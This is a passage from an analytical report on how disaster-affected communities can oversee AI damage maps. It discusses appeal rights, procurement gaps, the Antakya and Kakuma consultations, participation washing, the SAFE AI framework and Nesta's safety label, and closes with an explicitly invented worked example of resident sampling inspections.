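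That protection covers only households in the declared disaster area. The president decides which counties qualify for help to individuals, and a household elsewhere cannot get a decision letter, so it has nothing to appeal. The state's governor can appeal within 30 days if the president refuses a declaration or leaves out an area. Residents can therefore challenge the triage of areas only by persuading their governor to appeal.

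Courts offer limited help. The federal disaster law, the Stafford Act, protects the government from liability for discretionary decisions, which would probably include most choices about priorities. Judges have been more willing to intervene when the government explains its decisions poorly. In November 2006 a federal judge ruled that FEMA's letters ending housing aid for people displaced by Hurricane Katrina were too vague for them to contest, and ordered the agency to give proper reasons. An appeals court soon suspended the part of his order that required FEMA to resume payments. No AI was involved, but the ruling supports the view that an appeal is of little use to people who do not know the reasons for the decision.

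### What suppliers' contracts let agencies find out

An aid organisation that wants to give proper reasons for a decision has to get them from its suppliers. Coppi's *Reinventing Humanitarian Aid Procurement for the Age of AI* (2026), a report for the digital-rights organisation Access Now, draws on 70 interviews with people in aid, technology, government and research. Even well-resourced agencies were worried about the risks when a supplier updates a product beyond what they originally bought, often because of contract terms and non-disclosure agreements. A non-disclosure agreement could prevent an agency from telling residents about a fault it knows of in a map.

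Checks before purchase were also weak. People who had worked on these contracts told Coppi that each side trusts the other to assess the risks to human rights, and nobody checks that either does. None of the organisations consulted had an official procedure for buying algorithmic systems. Many searched a product's specifications for telling keywords, and gave more scrutiny to requests from teams that protect vulnerable people than to those from administrative offices. A mapping tool ordered by an information-management office might therefore get a fairly light check.

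Organisations start using many AI systems without purchasing them. Coppi describes AI features arriving in updates to software that an organisation already owns, or through accounts that staff open themselves. A free damage map is even easier to miss, because a coordinator can download one from the Humanitarian Data Exchange and use it to rank a town's districts the same afternoon, without involving anyone who vets suppliers.

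The clearest dispute over responsibility comes from outside disaster aid. The US National Eating Disorders Association used a chatbot, Tessa, that gave only answers researchers had written in advance. The supplier, Cass, then added generative AI in an upgrade, and Tessa began giving users potentially harmful advice. Cass says its contract allowed the upgrade, while the association says nobody told it and it would not have agreed. A supplier of damage maps could cause a similar dispute by retraining its model between two hurricanes. The recall an agency had measured in the first hurricane would then no longer apply.

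Some of Coppi's interviewees opposed stricter purchasing rules, arguing that more forms would burden overstretched staff without stopping systems that bypass procurement. That objection is reasonable, since many systems do bypass it. Some also said that the sector had recorded no concrete harm from AI. Others replied that nobody was tracking such harm, and their argument is stronger for damage maps, because a family that the map missed will not appear in any incident log. Access Now campaigns for stronger digital rights, and its interviews cannot show how common each problem is. But few complaint channels can handle a dispute over data, which is consistent with its finding that most aid organisations have not yet defined what recourse affected people have.

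Few aid organisations seem to have their own written rules for AI. In a January 2026 survey of aid workers, 23% said their organisation had a formal AI policy, barely more than in mid-2025, and 45% said it had none (Humanitarian Leadership Academy, *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence?*, 2026).

| Respondents working for | Share reporting a formal AI policy |
|---|---|
| Local organisations | 13% |
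| Private companies | 22% |
| International NGOs | 31% |
| UN agencies | 39% |

The 1,729 respondents chose to take part, and many may work for the same few large agencies, so these are shares of people, not organisations. Some may also not have known that their organisation had a policy. Even so, the gap between local organisations and UN agencies is wide, and staff of local organisations were the most likely to use AI every day. They are also often the only people in the aid chain whom a family on a missed street can find and ask.

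A policy might not help that family much. Most respondents used AI for tasks such as writing and translation, and fewer than 10% used it for work such as coding, forecasting or analysing satellite images. Rules written for a chatbot on a staff member's laptop may not cover a ranking of neighbourhoods that another organisation sends by email.

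## What do affected people say when asked about these tools?

Officials, suppliers and aid workers wrote the laws, contracts and staff policies that govern AI in disaster aid. Survivors have had few chances to say what they think of the software that scores their homes. The best-documented occasion was in November 2024 in Antakya, a Turkish city devastated by the February 2023 earthquakes.

### The Antakya workshops

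*How to manage AI risks*, by the British innovation foundation Nesta, describes two workshops Nesta ran with 24 local residents about ADA, the Red Cross's damage-mapping software. Nesta wanted to know whether survivors could have a useful conversation about an AI tool that might affect them, and whether aid organisations could use their advice. According to Hale, in *How can humanitarian organisations use AI safely?*, a trainer from a local organisation and a member of Nesta's staff led the workshops in Turkish.

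The method was a form of deliberative polling, in which people learn about a subject and argue about it before they answer. Residents of Antakya watched short animations about how people assess damage now, what AI is, how ADA works, where it fails and which safety measures might help. Between the animations, they discussed how they would feel about aid workers using such a tool in their city. They also put questions to experts and voted in polls along the way. They weighed faster and safer assessments against the risk that the tool would underestimate damage and so distort who got aid.

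By the end, 92% of them (22 people) were positive about using the tool in future responses in their area. The same share thought it important that aid organisations involve people like them in decisions about AI. They chose staff training and continued monitoring of the tool's impacts as the safety measures organisations should put in place first, and also ranked checking the tool's results highly.

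Some participants doubted that human assessors were more reliable than AI. Many first responders were local people whom the earthquake had also harmed. One resident said that in such a disaster "humans are deeply affected, which could make their assessments less accurate", and expected AI to judge damage without emotion.

Two ground surveys of the Turkish earthquakes often disagreed about which buildings had collapsed, which gives this view some support. But their disagreement doesn't show that ADA would make fewer mistakes, because satellite images show only what is visible from above. Hale adds that people can hold a human assessor accountable for a mistake, while it may be hard to work out who is responsible when an AI system makes one. Turkish owners could also object to an inspector's finding, but damage maps usually come with no procedure for objecting.

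Nesta used the results to write a prototype "AI Safety Label" for ADA in southern Turkey. The label summarises which risks the residents found acceptable and which safeguards they wanted. It also includes the Red Cross's own technical evaluation and a recommendation on whether to use the tool.

### What the 92% can show

If Nesta had drawn the 24 residents at random from the whole city, 22 positive answers would be compatible with support of about 73% to 99%, a clear majority even at the low end. Who attended is a bigger source of uncertainty than the sample size. A workshop in Antakya 21 months after the earthquakes could not easily include survivors who had moved away, and people who agree to spend a session discussing AI may be unusually open to it.

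The organisers also chose the tool, wrote the animations and drew up the list of safeguards. Nesta lists underestimated damage among the risks residents discussed, but gives no figure for how much damage ADA might miss. That figure could matter a lot, because the similar model that the Netherlands Red Cross tested did far worse in some disasters than in others. A resident might welcome a map that misses one damaged home in ten but reject one that misses half, and we can't tell from a "positive" vote which she had in mind.

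The ranking of safeguards has a similar limit. An agency trains its own staff and usually monitors its own work, and these safeguards may never reach the homes that the map missed. Someone living in one of those homes might care most about a right to demand an inspection, but a ranking can show this only if that right is on the list.

Nesta's later work in Britain suggests that people can approve of a tool and still have serious reservations about it. Nesta's *The AI Social Readiness process* describes 18 workshops in May and June 2025, in which 144 people assessed Consult, a government tool that sorts the public's replies to official consultations. Most felt positive about it. But according to Nesta's *AI Social Readiness Advisory Label Report* (2025), only 45% thought the benefits outweighed the risks, while 29% thought the opposite. The stakes were much lower than in Antakya, because sorting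 a comment badly does not leave anyone without shelter.

The share of British participants who trusted public bodies to use AI responsibly rose from 34% at the start of the sessions to 45% at the end. They may have learned something reassuring and true, or they may have responded to friendly organisers and well-made videos. To guard against the second possibility, Nesta had an independent expert review the technical information and had the videos checked for balance. But a before-and-after poll can't distinguish between the two explanations.

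### The organisers' reply

Nesta has found that people engage better with a specific use of AI than with AI in the abstract, which it offers as an answer to the common objection that AI is too complicated for such discussions. People also compare the tool with what they have now, while experts tend to compare it with a perfect version. One workshop participant in Antakya, who had a primary school education, said, "I've never had the chance to learn what AI is", and felt able to explain it to others afterwards. *Why community engagement is the smart strategy for AI in humanitarian response*, by CDAC Network, an alliance that works on communication with people in crises, makes a similar case from Kenya. The network found young people in Kakuma refugee camp eager to discuss technology once it had explained the main trade-offs in familiar terms.

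This convincingly defends people's competence. Someone who has watched inspectors go down her street after an earthquake knows a good deal about how damage is assessed without a satellite map, probably more than the engineers who built the model.

It is less convincing on the choice of tool. A concrete case makes for a better discussion, but in Antakya the organisers chose the case beforehand. They could have kept the discussion concrete and still offered a choice by asking residents to compare ADA with other uses of the same money, such as extra inspection teams or a phone line for neighbourhood leaders. A vote for ADA would then have shown that residents preferred it to a realistic alternative.

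Davies (2025), in *SAFE AI Roundtable*, defends small groups on different grounds. He suggests that when money is short, good participation may depend less on large numbers than on bringing a few people with relevant experience, and enough support, into decision-making. Twenty-four people could be enough for that, but the Antakya residents took part in a workshop, and the Red Cross makes its decisions about ADA elsewhere.

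### Pilots in which people changed a model

Nesta had earlier tried involving people while a tool was still being built. Its *Localising AI for crisis response* describes two prototypes that Nesta developed with the Red Cross societies of Nepal and Cameroon. The Nepalese model predicted which non-food relief items different kinds of households in different regions would need most. The Cameroonian tool let Red Cross volunteers check COVID-19 rumours by text message and get advice on how to respond. Fellows with experience in data science and humanitarian work helped build the tools. The project ran for 16 months and is now closed, according to Elrha's *Collective Crisis Intelligence for Frontline Responders*.

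Participants in the projects that Peach and Berditchevskaia describe in *Local communities should be part of designing humanitarian AI* had more to decide than those in Antakya. Communities helped create the training data, and they and frontline responders agreed on how to judge whether the tools worked. After community workshops in Nepal, the developers removed ethnicity from the model's inputs. In Cameroon, volunteers found a blind spot in the model.

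Removing ethnicity from the Nepalese model was a real change, and an accuracy test could not have settled whether to make it. People may object to an agency sorting them by ethnic group even if doing so improves its predictions. But removing ethnicity does not guarantee equal treatment. The model also distinguished between regions, and where ethnic groups are concentrated in particular regions, region can stand in for ethnicity. Somebody would still have to compare the model's errors across ethnic groups, which requires recording ethnicity for that check even though the model no longer uses it.

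There is little evidence on outcomes. Nesta presents both tools as proofs of concept, so the pilots show that participants can change a model, but not that anyone got better aid as a result. Red Cross volunteers are also not always the people who need help. Nesta found that taking part can increase trust in AI tools, but says more research is needed on why.

Nesta's *Participatory AI for humanitarian innovation* divides participation into four categories: consultation, contribution, collaboration and co-creation (as listed by Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023, in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*). The Antakya workshops were consultation, because ADA already existed and the residents gave their opinion of it. Participants in Nepal went beyond consultation, at least on the question of ethnicity.

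### The Kakuma consultation

A month after the Antakya workshops, a larger consultation took place in Kenya, in Kakuma refugee camp and the neighbouring Kalobeyei settlement, which together house more than 306,000 people. The residents are refugees and asylum seekers, not disaster survivors, but no consultation of disaster survivors about AI on the same scale appears to have been published.

CDAC Network and FilmAid Kenya, a media charity, had already filmed residents talking about what they would like AI to do for them, and showed the film in London in March 2024 (CDAC Network, *Why we urgently need a humanitarian manifesto for AI*). In December the two organisations returned to ask residents about how AI is designed and governed. *A Governance Framework for Humanitarians using AI* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports that trained local facilitators held structured focus groups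 with 193 people. Focus groups are good at bringing out a range of concerns and the reasons behind them, but they cannot show what share of the camp holds each view. The 193 participants were fewer than one in a thousand of its residents.

Residents' answers went into the SAFE AI framework, which is guidance for aid organisations that use AI. In *Community-in-the-loop*, CDAC Network's director, McElhinney, writes that residents raised questions about trust, accountability and who bears the consequences when a system fails. She credits them with challenging the project's assumptions about neutrality and how risk is shared. Under the finished framework, aid organisations should inform people when AI shapes decisions about them and give them ways to challenge those decisions.

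It is hard to say how much of this came from Kakuma, because the framework also drew on more than a year of consultations with aid workers, technology companies, academics and donors, many of whom would have asked for much the same things. The framework is also not binding. A resident who contributed could find her camp named in it, but she could not use it to make an agency answer her.

The organisers' own report, CDAC Network's *Addressing power dynamics in participatory AI for crisis-affected communities* (2025), concludes that the exercise revealed critical limitations in current approaches to participatory AI. An academic paper on the findings, *From experimentation to engagement* by Suge and colleagues (2026), reports residents' experience of being ignored and argues that power limits participation more than a lack of knowledge about AI does.

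The Antakya workshops support the argument that ignorance is not the main obstacle. At least some residents seem to have learned more about AI from the animations, but this gave them no more control over whether the Red Cross would use it.

Events in Kakuma itself suggest the same thing. Aid agencies there used to give every refugee food and cash according to family size. Refugee Law Initiative's *Rethinking Refugee Differentiated Assistance Model* (2025) describes the system that the World Food Programme and the UN refugee agency introduced in 2025, which sorts refugees by vulnerability and self-reliance. Bahana Mirindi Hydrogene argued in The New Humanitarian that agencies "consulted" refugees only after designing the policy. According to Pourzand's summary in *A New Approach to Refugee Inclusion* (2025), rations fell to 40%, people labelled self-reliant lost their aid, and protests broke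 out. This is one critic's account at second hand, and the agencies would probably describe events differently. By this account, though, refugees could understand the ration cuts without understanding machine learning, and they still had no say.

McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE AI Tools and Guidance*, point out that communities cannot exercise authority over a system they have had no means to understand. Whoever explains the system also has considerable influence over the answers communities give, so lack of understanding and lack of authority are harder to separate than Suge and colleagues' argument might suggest.

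No one seems to have published a consultation of disaster survivors about AI since Antakya. Newer research has looked at people who use AI themselves. For example, *Responsible GenAI Use During Active Armed Conflict* (2026), a November study of Sudan's Emergency Response Rooms, examines how community responders use generative AI. Those responders may know far more about local conditions than an agency's head office does, but their experience with a chatbot is weak evidence of how a family would feel about a distant analyst scoring its house. Davies warns that consultations too often seek out people with direct access to AI and overlook those whose lives it affects from a distance.

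### Participation washing

Participation washing, or consultation that lends legitimacy to a decision it could not change, is much older than AI. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, trace it to British colonial rule in the 1920s, when administrators governed through local chiefs and could present this as local participation. They also cite a French protest poster from May 1968 that conjugates "to participate", starting with "I participate" but ending with "they profit".

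Delgado and colleagues analysed 80 papers on self-described participatory AI and interviewed 12 of the people who wrote them. Most projects consulted people on particular settings but did not let them make the key design decisions. The interviewees often wanted to hand over more power but ran short of time and money. Some projects used stand-ins for the people affected, including algorithmic ones. Delgado and colleagues also discuss "pseudo-participation", critics' term for letting people only choose between or assess options that somebody else has set. The ranking of safeguards in Antakya comes close to that description.

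McElhinney and colleagues use "participation washing" for any consultation in which communities hold no real decision-making authority. By that definition, the Antakya workshops would qualify, and so would the Kakuma consultation that informed their own framework. The definition seems too broad, since even a researcher who openly asks people for their views and promises nothing more would be guilty of participation washing.

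Under the narrower definition, participation washing depends on how an organisation uses the answers. Nesta fairly described Antakya as a test of whether such conversations were feasible. But if an agency used ADA after the next Turkish earthquake and told its donors that 92% of survivors had approved, that would be participation washing. The 24 residents had not approved that particular use, and the agency would have been free to use the tool even if they had all voted against it. Aid workers told Nesta that they could not see their organisations signing up to the label without strong backing from donors or pilots led by large agencies.

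The British exercise went a little further, because the government team that built Consult published a reply to participants' concerns and accepted their recommendations, including one to explore alternatives to the OpenAI model it was using. The team had already been testing other models, so participants may have influenced its choices less than the reply implies. But they could later compare the reply with what the team did. Nesta's account of Antakya includes no comparable reply from the Red Cross.

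*The urban right to AI* (2026) argues that people tend to find participation tokenistic when it begins after others have fixed the objectives and the data, so cities should involve residents when they commission and buy a system. McElhinney and colleagues want aid organisations to involve communities even earlier, before anyone has proposed AI, and to treat a community's refusal as a legitimate result. They also want participants to be paid, because they regard co-design that relies on unpaid community labour as another form of participation washing.

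Davies suggests testing whether participation had any effect by seeing if the people it was meant to benefit can say what changed. Nepalese participants could point to a missing input, and residents of Antakya could so far point to a prototype label.

AI could also make participation washing easier. McElhinney warns that when agencies use AI to reanalyse old surveys and feedback, they risk creating "a false sense of participation". In the invented town, a coordinator could run last year's hotline records through a language model and report that she had taken residents' views into account. But the callers had never heard of the damage map, and they called before the walls in the old quarter collapsed, so the records would contain nothing about either.

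## What does meaningful oversight by affected people require?

The residents of Antakya contributed to a label, but they could not make the Red Cross act on it. Affected people oversee a system only if they can find out that an agency is using it, understand how it affects them, contest a result, and get the system changed or stopped. An agency can grant one of these powers without the others. If it publishes a damage map without contact details, residents know about the map but can do nothing about it. A hotline lets residents complain, but if its staff have never seen the map, nobody will connect the complaints with the ranking that caused the problem.

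### Four powers over a damage map

People in the old quarter of the invented town would need to know that the map exists, who made it, when the satellite took the picture, which agencies are using it, and whether it shows their streets as damaged, undamaged or unknown. All this would fit on a poster or in a short radio announcement. *SAFE AI Framework*, by McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, extends the right to know to people who never interact with a system but feel its effects, which describes nearly everyone in the area a damage map covers.

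The main obstacle is that agencies often could not make the announcement even if they wanted to. A coordinator may have downloaded the map, combined it with phone reports and sent out a ranking that mentions neither source. Several organisations may also use different maps, and nobody is responsible for telling residents about all of them. McElhinney and colleagues write that no one has yet asked, on behalf of affected people, who approved the use of humanitarian AI or by what standard.

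Residents can understand the map's effect without knowing about neural networks. The agency could tell people in the old quarter that their area is sixth of nine on the list, that the map shows 200 damaged buildings there, that satellite images cannot show walls that have fallen under intact roofs, and that nobody has yet checked how many such buildings the map missed. Residents could use this explanation straight away because they know about fallen walls that the agency doesn't know about.

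Agencies would struggle to give even that. They seldom have a recall figure for the current disaster, let alone for one neighbourhood, and they may not know how far the map influenced a ranking that also took account of road access and phone calls. A coordinator could find out by writing down a provisional ranking before opening the map and comparing it with the final one. This would take perhaps half an hour, which is hard to find during a disaster response.

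Residents can contest a ranking only if they can complain as a group and the agency sorts complaints by place as well as by topic. Most legal rights to an explanation or appeal concern decisions about individuals, so the right to complain as a group would usually have to come from the agency's own rules.

Whether residents can challenge the map depends largely on how much they have to prove. Showing that the map is wrong would take a survey they can't afford. The agency could instead be required to send a team within two days of receiving ten photographs of fallen walls from different streets, which residents can take with a phone. This lower standard would lead to some wasted visits. It would also favour neighbourhoods that are good at organising, so an agency should also have a way to find mistakes that doesn't depend on complaints.

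A damage map is hard to withdraw once it is on a public website, because nobody can recall the copies. An agency can still stop using it, and the coordinating body can take it down and tell everyone why. Smaller changes will often be better, such as marking the old quarter as unknown, moving it up the list, or lowering the cut-off at which a building counts as damaged. If the agency gave up the map entirely, teams might go back to relying on what they can see from the main road and miss people in other neighbourhoods whose damaged homes the map had found.

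An agency also cannot give residents more control than it has itself. The Harvard Humanitarian Initiative's *Humanitarian artificial intelligence begins before the model* describes the danger of humanitarian organisations using AI through infrastructure they do not control, often because it is the fastest, cheapest or only tool available. If a supplier delivers a finished map without the damage fractions behind it, the agency cannot change the cut-off, even when residents reasonably ask it to.

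### What SAFE AI asks of aid organisations

SAFE AI, the framework that drew on the Kakuma consultation, goes furthest towards turning these powers into procedures. CDAC Network, the Alan Turing Institute and the consultancy Humanitarian AI Advisory developed it with British government funding. Version 1.1 came out in May 2026, and version 1.2 replaced it in August. CDAC Network's *SAFE AI*, the project's website, still describes three tiers of risk, with co-design mandatory in the highest, and still lists independent assurance as the next step.

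In version 1.1, McElhinney and colleagues take an organisation through four stages: defining the problem, design, development, and deployment. Each stage ends in a "decision gate", where the organisation decides whether to continue and may conclude that it should not use AI at all. The amount of work depends on the tier.

| Tier | What the AI does | Typical time | Co-design with communities |
|---|---|---|---|
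| 1 | Gives internal advice that staff can easily reverse | 1–2 days | Not expected in full |
| 2 | Influences prioritisation, targeting or operations, with human oversight | 1–2 weeks | Targeted |
| 3 | Directly affects access to aid, protection or information | Varies | Mandatory in full |

The organisation records its decisions in a Transparency Card. For Tiers 2 and 3, the card covers the system's purpose, data, suppliers, risks and safeguards, and names the person who answers for it. The organisation should publish the card's opening section, including key performance figures and known limitations, before the system goes live. It should also tell communities, through channels they already use, how to challenge decisions. McElhinney and colleagues suggest a good test of the card's accessibility, which is whether a frontline worker could share it with a resident during a routine conversation.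 If a card for the invented town's map passed this test, the old quarter's residents would have most of what they need to find out about the map and understand it.

For Tier 3, communities must have real influence over whether the organisation builds the system and how it works. In their guidance on co-design, McElhinney and colleagues say that communities should be able to trigger a review at a decision gate and require the system to pause or stop. If the organisation cannot arrange this, it should not deploy the system.

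Under the framework, contracts should also give organisations the right to audit a system's documentation, the origin of its training data, its logs and its performance, during the contract and for a period afterwards. For Tiers 2 and 3, the contract should allow outside auditors and let the organisation share the findings. Suppliers should also have to give notice of changes to their models. The organisation should treat a refusal of these terms as a reason not to buy. These terms would directly address the secrecy and unannounced upgrades that aid workers described to Access Now.

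### Testing SAFE AI on a damage map

The framework is unclear about which tier covers a map that ranks areas for help. The map seems to belong in Tier 2, which includes "prioritisation" with human oversight and does not require full co-design or a community power to stop the system. But McElhinney and colleagues also list a system that recommends how to allocate resources in a disaster response as an example of Tier 3. They tell organisations to apply the co-design guidance in full when a system influences access to assistance or operates across several partners, and a widely shared damage map does both. Even for Tier 2, their impact assessment requires documented evidence that communities meaningfully shaped the design.

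Organisations in doubt should choose the higher tier, so a careful agency would put the map in Tier 3. But agencies make this choice themselves, and a hurried one could defend Tier 2. Human oversight is a weak reason for choosing the lower tier, since it rarely catches missed homes. It would make more sense to base the tier on what happens to people the map wrongly ranks low.

Timing is another difficulty. McElhinney and colleagues acknowledge that the framework particularly suits crises where operations are already running. Its one to two weeks of preparation are reasonable for a drought programme, but Microsoft's first map of the Venezuelan coast was ready within two days of the earthquakes. Formal reviews happen at least every three months for the busier Tier 2 and 3 systems, and agencies have usually distributed tents by then.

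The framework requires staff to tell the person responsible for a Tier 2 or 3 system about a suspected incident within 24 hours, without waiting for proof. Incidents include serious exclusion that communities report, so fifty calls from the same few streets would qualify if somebody noticed the pattern. The framework also warns organisations that a long period without recorded incidents may mean that their reporting does not work.

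One condition is that an organisation should pause, redesign or stop if affected people have no clear and accessible way to question the system or seek a remedy. Taken literally, this would rule out most current damage maps, because hardly anyone can question them. But giving up the maps might leave remote villages waiting longer for aid, so agencies should treat the condition as a requirement to create a way for people to object. That would still be a large change from current practice.

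Version 1.1 is also inconsistent about whether communities can stop a system. It refers to their "rights to consultation and veto", which would let residents demand a pause. But in its description of the gate after deployment, a senior manager makes the final decision on every outcome, including whether to pause or shut down the system, so residents can only ask for a pause. An agency that wants to grant a veto would have to specify who holds it, how many of them must agree, and how quickly the manager must comply.

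A coordinator who downloads a free map has no contract that could include an audit clause, and she may not even think of herself as deploying an AI system. Under the framework, an organisation that uses an open-source model should assign the monitoring to its own staff. If twenty agencies download the same map, each could write its own Transparency Card, but more likely none would. The body that circulates the map could instead write one card for everybody and attach it to the file.

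No outsider yet checks whether organisations do any of this. McElhinney and colleagues acknowledge that, in the current phase, organisations monitor themselves, approve their own systems and decide whether to keep using them. They plan an independent audit body for a second phase, which needs funding. Minimum tests and accuracy thresholds for each tier are also left to that phase. For now, an agency could publish a card that reports a recall of 40% without breaking any rule on accuracy. The card is an account of the agency's conduct, but SAFE AI does not yet have what Bovens calls a forum to judge it.

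### Nesta's AI Safety Label

Nesta has been developing an AI Safety Label since August 2024, and it begins with the outside check that SAFE AI has left until later. Nesta describes the label as an independent assurance process with three parts: a technical review of the tool, an assessment of whether the organisation can use it properly, and feedback from communities on which risks they would accept. The process produces a recommendation about one tool in one place. This suits damage maps quite well, because Nesta could assess a tool for southern Turkey years before the next earthquake there.

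The prototype was not fully independent, since the Red Cross both developed the tool and did the technical evaluation. A label can also go out of date. A recommendation based on earthquakes and the old version of the model could mislead people if the developers retrain the model or the next disaster is a flood. A usable label would need an expiry date and a list of the hazards it covers.

Getting agencies to adopt a label may be harder than designing one. All the aid workers who spoke to Nesta wanted practical guidance and agreed that accountability to communities was important, but they doubted that their organisations would sign up unless donors or large agencies led the way. An agency has little incentive to sign up alone, because a good label brings it no money and a bad one could stop it from using a tool that other agencies still use.

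Donors could change that calculation by asking for the label. McElhinney and colleagues want donors to make SAFE AI a condition of funding too, including for the pooled funds that reach organisations closest to affected people. Agencies might then fill in labels and cards mainly to satisfy donors, as they did with digital feedback after Typhoon Haiyan. A donor could guard against this by tying its condition to what residents can do. For instance, it might release the second part of a grant only after a residents' panel confirms that the agency carried out the checks it promised.

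### Speed, cost and expertise

People trapped under concrete could die if an agency held back its first teams to consult residents of the old quarter. But residents and agencies can settle most of the rules beforehand, including how to treat areas hidden by cloud, how many missed homes to tolerate, and who will check the map. Hurricanes and monsoon floods come in known months, and governments know which cities are at risk of earthquakes, even though nobody can say when one will strike. McElhinney and colleagues also recommend using their framework to plan for sudden disasters. When one happens, the first teams leave at once, and the checks take place while they work.

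Where nobody has planned in advance, a realistic minimum in the first days is to tell people about the map, show on it which areas are unknown, and give out a phone number that residents can call about a whole street.

Cost is a serious objection to independent audits. McElhinney and colleagues cite a May 2025 industry estimate of £100,000 to £150,000 for one thorough six-week assurance exercise, and accept that most aid organisations could not pay for it alone. They want the sector to share the service because otherwise, they argue elsewhere, AI capability will follow funding and deepen existing inequalities of power. Sharing makes sense for damage maps because many agencies rely on the same few tools, so a single audit of HASTE or SKAI could describe that tool's blind spots for all of them. But an audit could not predict how well the tool would perform in the next disaster, since accuracy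 can vary widely even within one hurricane.

A local check should cost a tiny fraction of the price of an audit, even with training, transport and an engineer included. Ten residents inspecting homes for two days at US$40 a day each would earn US$800 in total. That money could otherwise buy tents, so the check is worth doing only where agencies are using the map to make decisions.

The objection that residents lack expertise is weaker. The Antakya and Kakuma consultations suggest that people can discuss AI sensibly once someone has explained it. In any case, the decision that matters most to residents is how many missed homes to accept in return for fewer wasted visits. This is not a technical decision, and a data scientist has no special authority over who should bear the risk of being missed.

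Some of the work does need training. A resident might mistake cracked plaster for structural damage or miss a cracked column, and someone has to draw a proper sample and calculate the margin of error. An engineer and a statistician could advise the residents, and should answer to them rather than to the agency.

### Who speaks for a community, and who might be exposed

The people who come forward to represent a neighbourhood may own the largest houses in it. Tenants, recent arrivals and families who have fled to relatives are easy to leave out, and neighbourhoods compete for the same assessment teams. McElhinney and colleagues advise organisations to identify marginalised groups at the start, reach people in several ways, and account for those who are affected by the system but take no part in its design. They also suggest giving community representatives and the organisation equal power,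 which would be a partnership on Arnstein's ladder.

An agency could draw a panel by lot from every neighbourhood and reserve seats for groups that a lottery might miss. Members would still disagree, and some residents would dislike the panel's rules. But without a panel, the agency's staff, who are also unelected, would set the rules alone. It also helps to separate setting the rules from finding errors. Panel members must speak for other people when they decide how many missed homes are tolerable. Inspecting homes at random to find errors doesn't require representatives, because a quiet family's house is as likely to be chosen as a community leader's.

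Publishing a map of individual buildings could put people at risk. Thieves could use it to find homes that may be empty or open to the street. A landlord or an official who wants to clear an informal settlement could use it as evidence that the houses are beyond repair. The risks are greater in places with armed groups.

Agencies can reduce this risk by publishing damage data for blocks of homes and letting each household look up its own building, as Turkey's government portal did. This makes errors harder for outsiders to spot, so the panel's advisers should see the full data in confidence. Withholding details achieves little if the mapping company has already published damage data for every building, so agencies and companies need to agree on what to publish before the disaster.

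Residents who criticise a map may need protection too. McElhinney and colleagues warn that participation can lead to threats, surveillance or reprisals. They recommend assessing these dangers with local partners before any activity begins, and letting people give feedback under a pseudonym or through a trusted go-between. For home inspections, the agency should therefore publish results by neighbourhood and keep the addresses private.

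### An invented hurricane season

There appears to be no published trial in which residents had all four powers over a damage map, so the following example is invented to show how those powers might work together. A coastal district has 30,000 homes and a hurricane season that runs from June to November. In April, the lead shelter agency meets 30 residents, most of them drawn by lot from every neighbourhood. It shows them a sample damage map and explains how many homes such maps have missed elsewhere. The residents point out that many houses in the old port have weak walls under sound roofs.

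The agency, the district council, the main donor and the panel then sign an agreement with these rules:

- The map will show homes hidden by cloud as unknown, and teams will visit every neighbourhood with many unknown homes in the first week.
- Within five days of the map's release, trained residents will inspect 100 randomly chosen homes that it marks as undamaged.
- If five or more of the 100 are damaged, the agency will stop treating unflagged homes as undamaged and will search the worst-affected area door to door within ten days.
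- The agency will keep back a third of its shelter supplies until the results are in.

The threshold of five balances the risk of missing families against the risk of searching unnecessarily. If 8% of the homes marked undamaged were really damaged, a sample of 100 would reach the threshold about 91% of the time. If only 2% were damaged, a sample would still reach it about 5% of the time, causing an unnecessary search. A panel that worried more about missed families could choose a threshold of three and accept more unnecessary searches.

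A hurricane strikes in September. Two days later, the map shows 4,000 homes as damaged, 20,000 as undamaged and 6,000 as unknown. The statistician randomly draws 100 of the homes marked undamaged in front of the panel, so that neither the agency nor the residents can choose homes that favour their side. Five pairs of residents each visit ten homes a day for two days. They look at the buildings only from outside, and no pair works in its own neighbourhood. An engineer rechecks 20 of the homes.

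They find that eight are damaged. The best estimate of the number missed is therefore 8% of 20,000, or 1,600 homes. Because the sample is small, the true share could be noticeably lower or higher. A standard formula for the 95% range, the Wilson interval, is

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here *p̂* is the share found damaged (0.08), *n* is the number of homes inspected (100), and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% range. The result is 4.1% to 15.0%, or roughly 800 to 3,000 missed homes, and even the lower figure is too many to ignore.

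The district can also use the inspections to calculate its own recall figure. Teams that visit the 4,000 flagged homes find that 3,400 are damaged. Adding the 1,600 missed homes gives about 5,000 damaged homes that the satellite could see, so the map's recall is 68%. The range for the missed homes puts recall between 53% and 81%. An agency that visited only the flagged homes would have learned only that 85% of the flags were correct, and might have been satisfied with the map.

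### Finding people who never complain

Suppose the agency also runs a hotline, and 60 of the 1,600 missed families call it. Even if staff handled every call perfectly, they would leave out the other 1,540 families, and they could not tell from the calls how many had been missed. Those families may not have heard of the map, may have lost their phones, or may assume a team is on its way. A random draw can still pick their homes, so the estimate includes people who have never contacted the agency.

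The inspectors have the addresses of only eight of the missed homes, and the agency still has to find the rest. The eight are in the old port, which helps the search because the panel singled out that area before the season and so could not have drawn its boundary to fit a chance cluster.

| Area | Homes marked undamaged | Inspected | Found damaged | Estimated missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old port | 5,000 | 25 | 6 | 1,200 |
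| Rest of the district | 15,000 | 75 | 2 | 400 |
| Total | 20,000 | 100 | 8 | 1,600 |

The estimate of missed homes in the old port is very rough, with a 95% range of about 600 to 2,200. It is too imprecise for ordering tents, but it leaves little doubt about where to search first. If 20 teams each check 25 homes a day, they can cover all 5,000 within the agreed ten days. The estimated 400 missed homes elsewhere are more scattered and harder to find. To reach those families, the agency should advertise the hotline widely and accept a photograph as enough reason to visit.

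The sample also has gaps. The statistician drew it from the map's building footprints, so it could not include a shack without a footprint. The inspectors can partly make up for this by noting any unlisted homes next to the ones they visit. The 6,000 unknown homes need separate visits. The inspections will not find families in undamaged homes who need other kinds of help.

### What makes the inspection count as oversight

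The inspection becomes oversight because eight damaged homes are above the threshold and the agency has already agreed what it must do in that case, so the manager cannot decide afterwards that eight is a small number. If the agency thanked the inspectors, put their photographs in a report to the donor and left its ranking unchanged, the residents would have supplied only free or cheap monitoring.

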